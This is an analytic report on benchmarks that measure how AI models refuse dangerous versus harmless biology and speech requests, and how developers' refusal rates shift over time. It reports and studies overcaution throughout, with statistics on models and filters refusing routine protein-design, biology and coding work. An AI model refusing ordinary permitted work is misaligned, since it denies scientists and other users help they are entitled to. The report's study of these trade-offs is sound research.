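Partial answers are a problem for utility scores too. Across all 19 models, 20.0% of responses to benign requests were refusals, and 38.0% were either refusals or partial answers. A biologist who gets half a protocol may be nearly as badly off as one who gets none, but a yes-or-no utility score would count the half protocol as a success if it contained enough of what the biologist wanted.

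### One model, two values of J

BioTIER and RefusalBench give very different impressions of Claude Opus 4.7:

- BioTIER: 95.5 + 78.7 − 100 = 74.2 points.
- RefusalBench: 100 − 76.6 = 23.4 points, or 0.234.

Opus 4.7 refused similar shares of dangerous requests in the two tests (95.5% and 100%) but very different shares of harmless ones (21.3% and 76.6%).

BioTIER's harmless requests cover immunology, biochemistry, cell biology and other fields, and many are short conceptual questions. RefusalBench's benign requests are all protein-design or related computing tasks, and often call for a protocol. Anthropic's models refuse some kinds of task far more often than others, even when the protein is an ordinary human one. Across the four models that Weidener and colleagues tested, the refusal rate rose from 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure to 83.6% for designing an enzyme. It reached 100%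 for making a protein more stable, although only three of the benign requests were of that type.

Even within BioTIER, the result depends on the mix of harmless requests. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 21 of the 60 close-to-boundary requests and seven of the other 84. If SecureBio had used only the close-to-boundary requests, the model's J would be about 60 points. With only the other 84, it would be about 87, more than ten points above its J on the full set, with no change to the model.

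Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative prompts with five models on 36 of their requests. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, mainly because one prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt. Companies that build products on these models write their own system prompts, so their customers may see refusal rates far from the published ones.

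### When the danger is hidden in a file

In BioTIER and RefusalBench, the danger is mostly visible in the request's wording. Wintermute and colleagues hid it in attached files. One task asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence in the file shows that the protein is toxic. The routine tasks come from published research but often contain words that sound alarming, such as "toxin".

The study covered ten models from four companies, most of them tested with more than one harness (the software that lets a model read files and use tools), for a total of 16 combinations. These combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazards, so their J would be negative.

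Most refusals came from API-level filters, which stopped requests before the model could examine the files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks in one configuration, while the model itself refused only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to the wording. Their test is especially hard for such filters because they removed obvious warning words from the hazardous tasks. They also say that some developers might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks, so the test doesn't measure over-refusal alone.

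LatchBio, a company that helped to build the benchmark, later reported that Grok 4.6 was the only model it had tested that scored above 50% on both halves. Nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself. In one case, Grok recognised a virus in a file that the testers had deliberately mislabelled. This suggests that developers can improve detection by letting a capable model examine the biology, which a keyword filter can't do.

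Its score could still improve a lot. LatchBio ranks models by a weighted sum but does not state the weights. If the halves counted equally, a model with 51% on both would score only two points higher than one that answered everything.

### Does safety have to cost utility?

The rank correlation of 0.89 in Cui and colleagues' OR-Bench results suggested a close trade-off. More recent studies differ on how strong it is. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no trade-off across 21 downloadable models. They compared the share of harmless requests that each model refused with the share of toxic requests that led it to produce unsafe content. The correlation was −0.032, whereas a trade-off would produce a strong negative correlation.

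That figure depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small model made for Indian users, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless requests and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of the toxic ones. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench results is about −0.40. Ranking all 21 models, including Airavata, instead of comparing their percentages gives about −0.3. These results show some sign of a trade-off, but a much weaker one than Cui and colleagues found.

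The two studies also measured different things. Cui and colleagues compared two refusal rates, so a model that refuses readily scores high on both. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a toxic request as safely handled if the model corrected its premise or gave a harmless reply, so a model could do well without refusing. Qwen-2.5-7B did well this way, refusing 0.8% of harmless requests and producing unsafe content for 0.16% of toxic ones.

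Unsafe content is also hard to grade. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated almost perfectly across the tested models (r = 0.990), but their rates of unsafe content correlated only weakly (r = 0.356). One judge flagged unsafe content in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to toxic requests, and the other flagged it in 1.12%. Errors of this size tend to hide any correlation that exists.

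Studies that include commercial models are more likely to find a trade-off. Wintermute and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between refusing routine tasks and refusing concealed hazards. But their 16 combinations come from only four companies, so the figure may mainly reflect the difference between Anthropic's filters and those of the other three. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models in *aiXamine*, with commercial providers' filters switched on, and concluded that stronger safety training systematically increases over-refusal. One model scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety but refused one in three harmless requests.

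The threshold model can reconcile these results. If developers differed only in their thresholds, the ranking by safety would be the exact reverse of the ranking by utility. If they differed only in d, utility would not vary and there would be no correlation. The correlation across a group of models therefore depends on whether their developers differ more in caution or in skill, and it doesn't measure what any one developer would have to give up.

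The loss of utility also depends on where a developer starts. With d = 2.75, raising the safety score from 50% to 73% lowers utility by only about one point, but raising it from 80% to 95% lowers utility by about ten. BioTIER's results follow this pattern. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning refused 77.3% of the dangerous requests and still answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones, whereas the models that refused more than 90% of the dangerous requests all lost at least ten points of utility. Most developers could probably refuse many more dangerous requests before legitimate users noticed.

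### How the weights change the winner

The table shows how much J's equal weighting of the two errors matters. Each model's penalty is w times the percentage of dangerous requests it answers, plus the percentage of harmless requests it refuses, so lower is better. When w is 1, the penalty is 100 minus J. The table uses RefusalBench's benign and dual-use results.

| Model | Dual-use requests answered | Benign requests refused | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 10 |
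|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 18.3% | 3.0% | 12.2 | 21.3 | 39.6 | 186.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 32.3% | 32.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% | 57.9% | 64.1 | 70.2 | 82.5 | 180.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.7% | 91.5% | 93.9 | 96.2 | 100.9 | 138.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 0.0% | 49.8 | 99.6 | 199.2 | 996.0 |

Grok 4.20 ranks first when the errors count equally, but Sonnet 4.6 overtakes it once w exceeds 1.6. At w = 10, Kimi K2.6, which refuses nearly everything, also scores higher than Grok 4.20. At w = 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B, which refuses almost nothing, ranks third of the six models.

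The weight w has to reflect both how common each kind of request is and how much harm a wrong response does, so a weight of 10 is not necessarily extreme. If one biology request in 1,000 is dangerous, a weight of 10 means that answering one dangerous request is about 10,000 times as bad as refusing one harmless request. Someone worried about a pandemic could easily think that ratio too low, while someone who thinks the information is already in textbooks would think it far too high.

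Deniz and colleagues did something similar with their own broader scores, reranking their models for six kinds of user and with 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but the order within each tier changed. A developer near the top of such a table could gain or lose several places because the publisher changed the weights.

Some models do better than others however one weights the two errors, which are answering dual-use requests and refusing benign ones. On RefusalBench, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use request, but Sonnet 4.6 refused far fewer benign ones. Sonnet 4.6 also refused more dual-use requests and fewer benign ones than GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. This is a good argument for SecureBio's decision to show both scores. Readers who would weight the errors differently can still see when a model is worse than a rival on both, and its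 developer can't defend it by appealing to different priorities.

### What a scorecard puts first

A scorecard can publish both safety and utility scores and still encourage developers to care about only one. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard tests models with requests about weapons, terrorism and crime that experts wrote to get round safeguards, each paired with a harmless request on a similar subject. Every model gets a risk score, which measures how much harmful detail its responses contain, and an over-refusal score. Scale AI says the ideal result is a low score on both, but it ranks models by risk alone and puts over-refusal in parentheses.

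Among older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet shares first place with OpenAI's o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 13.0 and an over-refusal rate of 21.1%, while o3 has 16.0 and 7.4%. If Scale AI added the two numbers, o3 would come second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ninth. A developer could climb the published ranking while ignoring over-refusal completely, though customers could still see the over-refusal rate in parentheses.

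*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a later version for Korea, also pairs every dangerous request with a harmless one, and reports the over-refusal results in an appendix. That is normal for a research paper, which has one main finding to explain, but it would be a poor choice for a tracker meant to influence developers through journalists and customers, because few of them read appendices.

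When scorecards each measure only one side, a change that improves a developer's score on one may lower its score on another. The AI Index from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, rates how well models reject antisemitic and extremist material. SpeechMap ranks laboratories by how readily their models produce contentious speech. A model that declines to write a speech for an extremist cause does well by the League's standard but adds a refusal to its SpeechMap record. The two scorecards might in principle balance each other, but a company can advertise whichever result suits it, and its customers may never see the other.

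The people who build a benchmark also have their own experience of the two errors. SecureBio works on preventing pandemics. Patrick Boyle, who helped to design BioSecBench-Refusal, uses AI for bioengineering and describes his daily experience of it as "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. These backgrounds may affect which requests the designers consider harmless and which number they put first, though neither makes the results wrong.

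### Which developers have something to gain

Most developers can barely raise their BioTIER utility scores, because their models already answer more than 98% of its harmless requests. They can only gain by refusing more of the dangerous ones, and the utility score would show if they did this by refusing harmless requests too. Anthropic is the main exception, since its strictest models could gain 10 to 24 points on utility but little on safety. So in mid-2026 the balanced incentive that SecureBio describes would encourage Anthropic to answer more harmless requests and nearly all other developers to refuse more dangerous ones.

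Some low safety scores don't call for a response. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the dangerous requests and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, far fewer than the company's most capable models. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's policy of reserving its strongest protections for those models. If a weaker model can't give much useful help with a biological weapon, its developer may have good reason not to strengthen its safeguards, and using a tracker that ignores capability would encourage refusals with little benefit.

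The developers with the lowest safety scores matter most for public safety. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests in most runs, and someone who tried the best combination of six models would get answers to 388. If Anthropic's safety score reached 100%, a determined person could still find out almost as much, although the answers might be less accurate if they came from a weaker model.

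Many of the most permissive models are ones that anyone can download. The best of these on safety, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the dangerous requests. Developers of downloadable models can't rely on filters, so they would have to change the model itself, and users could keep the old version. To make dangerous information much harder to get, a tracker would need to influence these developers, who have fewer ways to respond than most.

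These scores don't show why a developer chose its threshold. Anthropic's models might refuse more because of the company's safety policy, its fear of bad publicity or the limits of its filter, and a ranking taken on one day would look the same in each case. Finding out whether developers respond to published scores requires testing the same models again after publication, preferably alongside some that no tracker covers.

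## Repeated tests: how refusals changed before and after scores were published

The clearest documented response to a refusal tracker came from xAI in late 2025. Its new model, grok-4-fast, fully answered about 78% of SpeechMap's requests for contentious speech, although xAI's models usually answered more than 90%. A little while after SpeechMap published the result, someone from xAI asked for a retest. The company had edited the model's system prompt to reduce refusals. The share of requests fully answered rose from 77.5% to 94.1% for the version that reasons before replying, and from 77.9% to 97.9% for the version that replies directly.

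xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) carries the date 19 September, and SpeechMap described the retest around December, when Mistral's Large 3 model was new. Publication, repair and retest therefore took about three months at most. SpeechMap's totals work out at roughly 2,100 responses per model, so chance alone should seldom move a score by more than two or three points.

### How far the xAI case goes

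xAI asked SpeechMap to run the test again, which it didn't need to do if it only wanted to repair a fault by editing the prompt. It probably cared about the published score as well. This account comes from SpeechMap, which has an interest in it and calls the episode the project's first major success.

The repair took little effort because xAI didn't have to retrain anything. In the threshold model, a prompt edit looks more like a change in caution than an improvement in detection. SpeechMap's scores don't distinguish between the two because they reward only answering.

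According to xAI's model card, the system prompt added protection, on top of the model's safety training, against many of the undesirable behaviours in xAI's tests, which included harmful requests. If xAI later loosened the prompt, grok-4-fast may also have become more likely to answer dangerous requests. A safety score published beside SpeechMap's would have shown whether this happened.

The improvement did not carry over to every later model. Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% in reasoning mode but only 62.6% without reasoning, well below the score that had prompted the repair. As a result, xAI lost first place in SpeechMap's ranking of laboratories to Mistral. SpeechMap suggests that xAI may have tuned refusals only in reasoning mode, or that training the model to reason may have altered them as a side effect. Its update does not mention a request for a retest this time.

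Companies with different aims don't seem to have followed xAI. When SpeechMap reported this success, OpenAI ranked 16th and Anthropic 18th of 19 laboratories, and Anthropic was still near the bottom in the later update. xAI's earlier scores suggest that it already wanted its models to answer such requests, so SpeechMap's results showed that it had missed its own target. Anthropic may not share that target. One willing company's response is therefore weak evidence of how a developer that doesn't mind answering dangerous questions would respond to a safety score.

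Outsiders can no longer repeat the test. xAI withdrew the reasoning version of grok-4-fast from its API on 15 May 2026, according to a copy of xAI's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026). SpeechMap publishes all its data, so anyone can still check how it graded the responses, but they can't test whether the prompt edit changed anything else.

### When the grader changes

A comparison over time also needs the same grader throughout. SpeechMap uses a language model to sort each response into complete, evasive or denial, and a model's score is its share of complete responses. In early 2026 SpeechMap replaced its grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to cut the cost of grading one model from $9.91 to $0.66. It then regraded all 569,000 responses it had collected from 269 models.

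About 5% of the judgements changed, mostly into or out of the evasive category. The changes largely cancelled out, so the overall share of complete responses moved by only 0.14 percentage points. Individual models' scores moved much further. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gained 10.6 points, Google's Gemma 3 27B lost 8.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9% to 29.0%. Anthropic's laboratory score dropped from 42.9 to 39.3, although none of its models had changed. That 3.6-point drop is small beside xAI's gains of 17 and 20 points, but a shift of that size could easily hide a modest response by a developer or be mistaken for one.

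The new grader comes from a company that SpeechMap scores and that competes for first place. The old grader came from OpenAI, which SpeechMap also scores but which was far from first place. The regrading shows no clear sign of favouritism. xAI's laboratory score moved by at most one point, and some Google and NVIDIA models lost as much as Anthropic's did.

SpeechMap's method of choosing the grader is a less obvious source of bias. SpeechMap wanted a model whose provider would never block the offensive text that a grader has to read, and it tested the candidates on 100 of the answers that models were least willing to give. The requirement is sensible, but it favours graders from permissive companies. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reported that SpeechMap's maker, who goes by xlr8harder, had acknowledged in 2025 that the grading models could themselves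 be biased.

The new grader, Grok 4.1 Fast, didn't last long either. xAI gave two weeks' notice that it would shut the model down on 15 May 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog, citing xlr8harder. That was less than three months after SpeechMap had adopted it. BioTIER's three graders are also commercial models that their developers could withdraw. Any tracker meant to run for years will need to keep the old responses, regrade them with the new grader, and publish both sets of judgements, as SpeechMap did.

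### BioTIER's four re-runs

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models that they had first tested in May, using the same BioTIER requests and grading.

| Model | First run | Safety score, first run | Safety score, 2 July | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
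| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |

None of the utility scores moved by more than about two points. Opus 4.8 was the most stable, but its runs were only 35 days apart, compared with 51 or 52 days for the others.

The graders are unlikely to have caused these shifts. The same three models graded every response, so a change in one of them should have moved all four scores in a similar direction. Each tested model's scores also shifted in a consistent direction across most of the dangerous themes, which suggests a broad change in safeguards.

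SecureBio found that none of Gemini's refusals in May came from an API-level filter, but almost all of them did in July. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that a developer can improve safety without losing utility.

The threshold model gives a rough estimate of how much utility Gemini would have lost if it had only become more cautious. If its utility score was 98% in May, refusing 73.5% of the dangerous requests this way would have cut the score to about 91%. If it was 99.5%, the score would have fallen to about 97%. SecureBio saw utility shift by about two points at most. Better detection therefore probably explains at least part of Google's gain, but this is uncertain because the utility score is so close to 100%.

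The safety scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models fell instead, and their utility scores barely rose. A developer trying to improve its published BioTIER scores would hardly give up 12 or 15 points of safety for two points of utility. OpenAI and xAI may have wanted to help users with questions that BioTIER doesn't include, or they may have changed something else and not noticed the effect on biology.

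### Who could have seen the scores by July

SecureBio announced the tracker in July, after the re-runs, which the announcement describes. But by mid-June its general dashboard of biology tests was online and included BioTIER, which SecureBio presented as a measure of how well safeguards work. Developers therefore had about two weeks before 2 July to see a public score and respond, which is enough time to adjust a filter.

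Some developers may have known about the benchmark earlier. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a paper that studies biology refusals through a model's internal activity, mentioned BioTIER in May. The AI firms that helped fund BioTIER may have known even earlier, and SecureBio also tests some models before release.

This timing rules out a response to the tracker's launch, but not a response to the dashboard, to private results, or to the expectation that scores would soon appear. SecureBio doesn't claim that publication contributed to any of the four changes. It mentions that Google's update to its mental-health safeguards had recently made headlines, so Google may have been revising several safeguards at once.

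The re-runs are more useful as a record of how much refusals change when developers face little or no publicity. SecureBio has a baseline, though a slightly contaminated one, and it shows how hard the tracker's effect will be to detect.

### A small effect in a large drift

The four changes average +0.25 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 20 points. With only four models, a 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from roughly −31 to +31 points.

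If SecureBio had launched its tracker in mid-May, rerunning only Gemini would have shown a 28-point improvement, while rerunning only GPT-5.5 would have shown a 15-point drop in safety. Both changes happened without the tracker, so neither would have been evidence of its effect.

A comparison group helps, but it would have to be very large. SecureBio could publish scores for one group of models, keep them secret for another, and compare the average changes. The table gives the number of models this would take for an 80% chance of detecting the tracker's effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the background drift has a standard deviation of 20 points.

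| True effect of publication | Models needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 250 |
| 10 points | about 64 |
| 20 points | about 17 |

BioTIER covers ten developers. Models from the same company often share a filter, so developers are a better unit of comparison than individual models. With five developers in each group, an effect would have to be about 40 points for SecureBio to expect to detect it, and even Google's change was only 28 points.

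The standard deviation estimate of 20 points is imprecise because it comes from four models. The true value could be as low as 11 points, and then about 20 models in each group would be enough to detect a ten-point effect. It could also be much higher than 20 points.

Safety scores were also rising from one generation of models to the next before anyone published them. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9–12% of BioTIER's dangerous requests, while its Gemini 3 models refused about 45–54% in the first round of tests. OpenAI's models went from about 11–26% in the GPT-4 generation to 47–73% in the GPT-5 generation. A tracker launched between two generations would appear to have caused the whole increase, so scores would have to rise faster after publication than before to show that publishing them had an effect.

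### Repeated tests by other groups

RefusalBench, the protein-design benchmark, has the most detailed comparison of successive models from one company. In its May 2026 results, Weidener and colleagues found a Youden's J of 0.671 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.667 for Opus 4.6, but 0.234 for Opus 4.7. All three models refused every dual-use request, so the score fell only because the refusal rate for benign requests rose, from 33.3% for Opus 4.6 to 76.6% for Opus 4.7.

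In individual runs, Opus 4.7 refused in 112 cases where Opus 4.6 had not, and the reverse happened once. When each request is classified by the majority of its runs, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had not, and 21 of those were benign. BioTIER's utility scores show a similar dip for Opus 4.7, followed by a recovery in Opus 4.8.

Pressure to avoid under-refusal could produce this pattern, but Weidener and colleagues don't attribute it to a published score. RefusalBench can't have been the cause, because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, before the benchmark's requests existed. Higher risk doesn't obviously explain it either, since Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7's biological-risk capabilities effectively the same as Opus 4.6's.

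The series also doesn't show how each model behaved at launch, because Weidener and colleagues tested all three in May 2026. They found that nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which they think is consistent with a filter. If Anthropic had changed its filters since Opus 4.5 came out in 2025, the May result for that model would reflect the newer filter.

AI Watchman, by Dai and colleagues, comes closer to a continuous record because it asks models every two weeks to repeat passages from Wikipedia. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the models. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

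Other changes came without an announcement. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began to refuse text on medication abortion. At about the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that would let people sue anyone who sends abortion pills by post. Dai and colleagues note the timing, as they do for the war in Gaza and GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel, but leave the causes for others to investigate. They don't attribute any of the changes to their own website.

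Testing every two weeks can rule out some possible causes of a change in score. If a score changes between 1 and 15 September, a report published on 20 September didn't cause it, unless the developer saw the report early. BioTIER's seven-week gap leaves many more possible causes.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found that refusals fell over a longer period. It first tested six leading systems in February 2024 and criticised them for refusing lawful but controversial requests. An update in April 2025 found signs of greater openness, and a larger study that October, with eight models, again found lower refusal rates than in 2024. Its director, Jacob Mchangama, writes in Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters* that for the first two rounds his team put 268 requests to popular chatbots, repeated the test about a year later, and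 found that most models had become less restrictive.

This is consistent with developers responding to the criticism, but the think tank doesn't claim credit, and there are other explanations. Companies had replaced their models in the meantime. In February 2025, shortly after a new administration took office in Washington, OpenAI announced a policy change in favour of "intellectual freedom". The October study also used only 64 requests per model, so a refusal rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That sample is large enough to detect a large fall across the industry but not a modest response by one company.

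Developers' models can also change in opposite directions after the same publication. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested again whether models will try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved and almost never complied with requests for such persuasion, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had got worse and complied with almost any of them, without a jailbreak.

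Their summary doesn't link either change to the earlier results. If publishing those results helped, it didn't help enough to stop Google's model from getting worse. A few months later, Google added the filter that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's biology score by 28 points. Developers seem to handle one subject at a time, so a tracker for biology may do little for other dangers.

AI companies often don't respond publicly to published comparisons. In July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board reported that ten commercial models were less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Associated Press asked several AI companies for their views and got no immediate reply, according to its article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*. A company may still act later, or act without telling anyone. But the silence skews the record towards companies that reply.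 SpeechMap knows about xAI's response because xAI wrote to it, and would have no record of a company that read its score and did nothing.

### A design that could find the effect

SecureBio plans to update the tracker as new models come out. That will keep the tracker current, but it will miss changes to existing models, and the re-runs found three of those among four models. To measure its own effect on developers, SecureBio would need to test on fixed dates and control who sees which scores when. A workable design might go as follows:

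1. Test every model every two weeks for at least three months before publishing anything, recording whether each refusal comes from the model or from a filter.
2. Draw lots to decide when each developer's scores become public. A third might appear at once, a third after four months and the rest after eight.
3. Send each developer its results privately some weeks before its publication date.
4. Hold back some topics altogether, so that neither developers nor the public learn the scores or see the requests.
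5. Keep a dated log of every message from a developer and every safeguard change that a developer announces.

Drawing lots for publication dates helps separate the effect of publication from the background trend. Suppose the first group's average safety score rises from 60% to 78% after publication, while the average for developers still waiting rises from 60% to 72%. The estimated effect is 18 − 12 = 6 points. If SecureBio let developers choose their dates, those expecting to improve might volunteer first, which would make the estimate too high.

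The private results in the third step separate two reasons for changing a model. If a developer fixes a fault as soon as it sees those results, the test was useful but publicity wasn't necessary. If the score changes only shortly before publication or afterwards, the developer is more likely to be responding to what others will think.

Frequent testing also leaves less time for drift that could hide an effect of publication. If changes accumulate at random, their standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so 20 points over 52 days becomes about 10 points over 14 days. With half the standard deviation, a study needs a quarter as many models to detect the same effect. But a two-week window would catch only fast responses, such as a new filter or an edited prompt.

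The topics held back in the fourth step could help even more. Each model's drift in the BioTIER re-runs mostly went in the same direction across themes, so subtracting the change on held-back topics from the change on published ones should remove much of that drift. If the remaining difference had a standard deviation of five points, about ten models would be enough to detect a five-point effect.

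But this comparison has a serious weakness, because a developer that responds to a bad score by improving its detection across all of biology will raise its scores on the secret topics too. Subtracting that rise would remove the broad improvement SecureBio hopes for and leave only narrow repairs or gaming. The staggered dates are therefore best for finding out whether a developer responded at all, and the secret topics for finding out what kind of response it made.

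The log of messages may be the most valuable part, and it takes almost no effort to keep. The xAI case is convincing without a statistical comparison because someone asked for a retest. SecureBio would learn more from a few more cases like it, involving companies that scored badly on safety, than from a large study with too few developers. It would also have to record failures, including developers that received a bad score and never replied.

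This plan has practical drawbacks. Withholding a bad score for eight months denies customers and regulators information they might want, which is awkward for an organisation that exists to reduce biological risk. Developers in the waiting groups will see their rivals' scores and may act before their own appear, which would make the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller than the real one. SecureBio also can't run the experiment on the 52 models whose BioTIER scores it has already published.

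The unnamed theme could still be informative, because most of those models answered every request on it and new refusals would be easy to notice. If models from developers with access to BioTIER's requests start to refuse on that theme while other developers' models keep answering, access to the test is the most likely reason. This evidence would be suggestive at best, because there are only 12 requests and the developers who ask for access may be the ones that care most about safety anyway.

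SecureBio intends to extend BioTIER to other languages and to chemical, radiological and nuclear subjects, which would allow a cleaner comparison of refusals before and after publication. It could run the chemical requests on every model for several months without publishing the results, then release the scores for a few randomly chosen developers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI already know that such trackers exist, so they may tighten their chemistry safeguards before seeing a score. The unpublished results would show that too, if SecureBio began testing before it told anyone when the results would appear.

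## Documents and rules: who acts on refusal scores

SecureBio's re-runs showed that refusal rates can change a lot within two months, but not why. Developers' documents sometimes give a reason. The most detailed ones from 2026 come from Anthropic, which attributed changes to its safeguards to user complaints, a US government order and its own risk assessments.

### Anthropic's own pair of scores

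Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out in September. The two are the same model, but Fable is for the public and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. The card reports how often each model handled harmful requests safely and how often it refused harmless ones, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through the API without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer service.

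| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests worse than the three older models, and this two-sided scorecard reports that result in its summary.

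Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's strict grading flagged many such responses, even when they discouraged drug use. A developer that wanted to raise the score could train the model to leave out this kind of safety advice, which might not make drug users safer.

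The system prompt seems to work mainly by making the models more cautious. Adding it only slightly changes d, the threshold model's measure of detection, from about 4.9 to 4.8 for Opus 5 and from about 4.4 to 4.6 for Sonnet 5. The two Fable models refused too few harmless requests on the API for a reliable estimate.

These values are far above the 2.75 that fits several leading models on BioTIER. Anthropic describes its test requests as clearly harmful or clearly benign, so they are probably much easier to tell apart than BioTIER's. Because the scores are already close to perfect, the test can detect a serious failure but can't show much improvement.

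The table's bigger weakness is that it leaves out the filters. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal in the policy areas it had tested, while a filter was blocking almost all biology requests. The reported rates were true and Anthropic was open about the filter, but a biologist who relied on the over-refusal figure would have wrongly expected the model to answer. An outside tracker that tests the model as customers receive it would have detected the blocking.

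For cybersecurity, the same card does report tests of the filters. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack the safeguards, which tests only for under-refusal. One tester, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

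The card's sections on harmful and harmless requests use Anthropic's own test items and cite no outside refusal tracker. Other sections report outside tests of the model's capabilities, including a bioinformatics benchmark from LatchBio, which also helped build BioSecBench-Refusal. So Anthropic is willing to publish an outsider's figures, at least on capability.

Before release, OpenAI, Google and xAI also test how their models handle harmful requests. Each company uses its own requests and grading, so readers can't compare the results with Anthropic's. That is a good reason to want a common test, whether or not developers respond to it.

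### Do developers compete on over-refusal?

Weidener and colleagues say that leading developers now openly compete on over-refusal, claiming fewer false refusals with each generation of models. Their only sources for this are XSTest and OR-Bench, which show that academics measure over-refusal but not that companies compete on it.

Anthropic's announcements support part of the claim. Anthropic described Opus 5 as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Then came a run of percentages:

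- In August, its new biology filter for Fable 5 cut biology-related blocks by about 85%.
- In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* advertised 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity.
- In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

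If the two biology figures are comparable, and Fable 5.1 kept the August filter, Fable 5.2 blocks about 91% fewer biology requests than Fable 5 did at launch (0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09).

Anthropic probably put these numbers in its launch material because it thought customers cared. But all these percentages compare its safeguards with its own earlier ones, not with a rival's, so they are poor evidence of competition between companies. They are also hard to interpret. Part of the September improvement came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. The November figures count all blocks, whether right or wrong, so they can fall because the filter has improved, because it has become laxer, or because biologists have stopped asking. Anthropic said that the new safeguards were as robust as the old ones.

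A tracker with a fixed set of requests avoids most of these problems, but it would still have trouble with safeguards that users can't see. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement in which Anthropic apologised, after launching Fable 5, for making some of its safeguards invisible. Invisible safeguards had let the company aim more narrowly and ship quickly with very few false positives. Visible ones are easier to get round, so the company expected more false positives while it improved the filters. Openness about safeguards can therefore reduce utility, at least for a while.

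### What buyers have done

Some customers have a strong reason to care about refusals. Weidener and colleagues point out that automated research often chains several steps, such as predicting a protein's structure and then designing a sequence, so a refusal at one step stops the whole run. They cite a test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

Individual scientists have complained too. In July *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), from a biosecurity newsletter, reported that its author couldn't get Fable 5 to do anything remotely related to biology, including interpreting data from a chemical analysis. It also described a study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which Anthropic's models refused most of the biological tasks. The refusals made it hard for the researchers to judge what the models could do.

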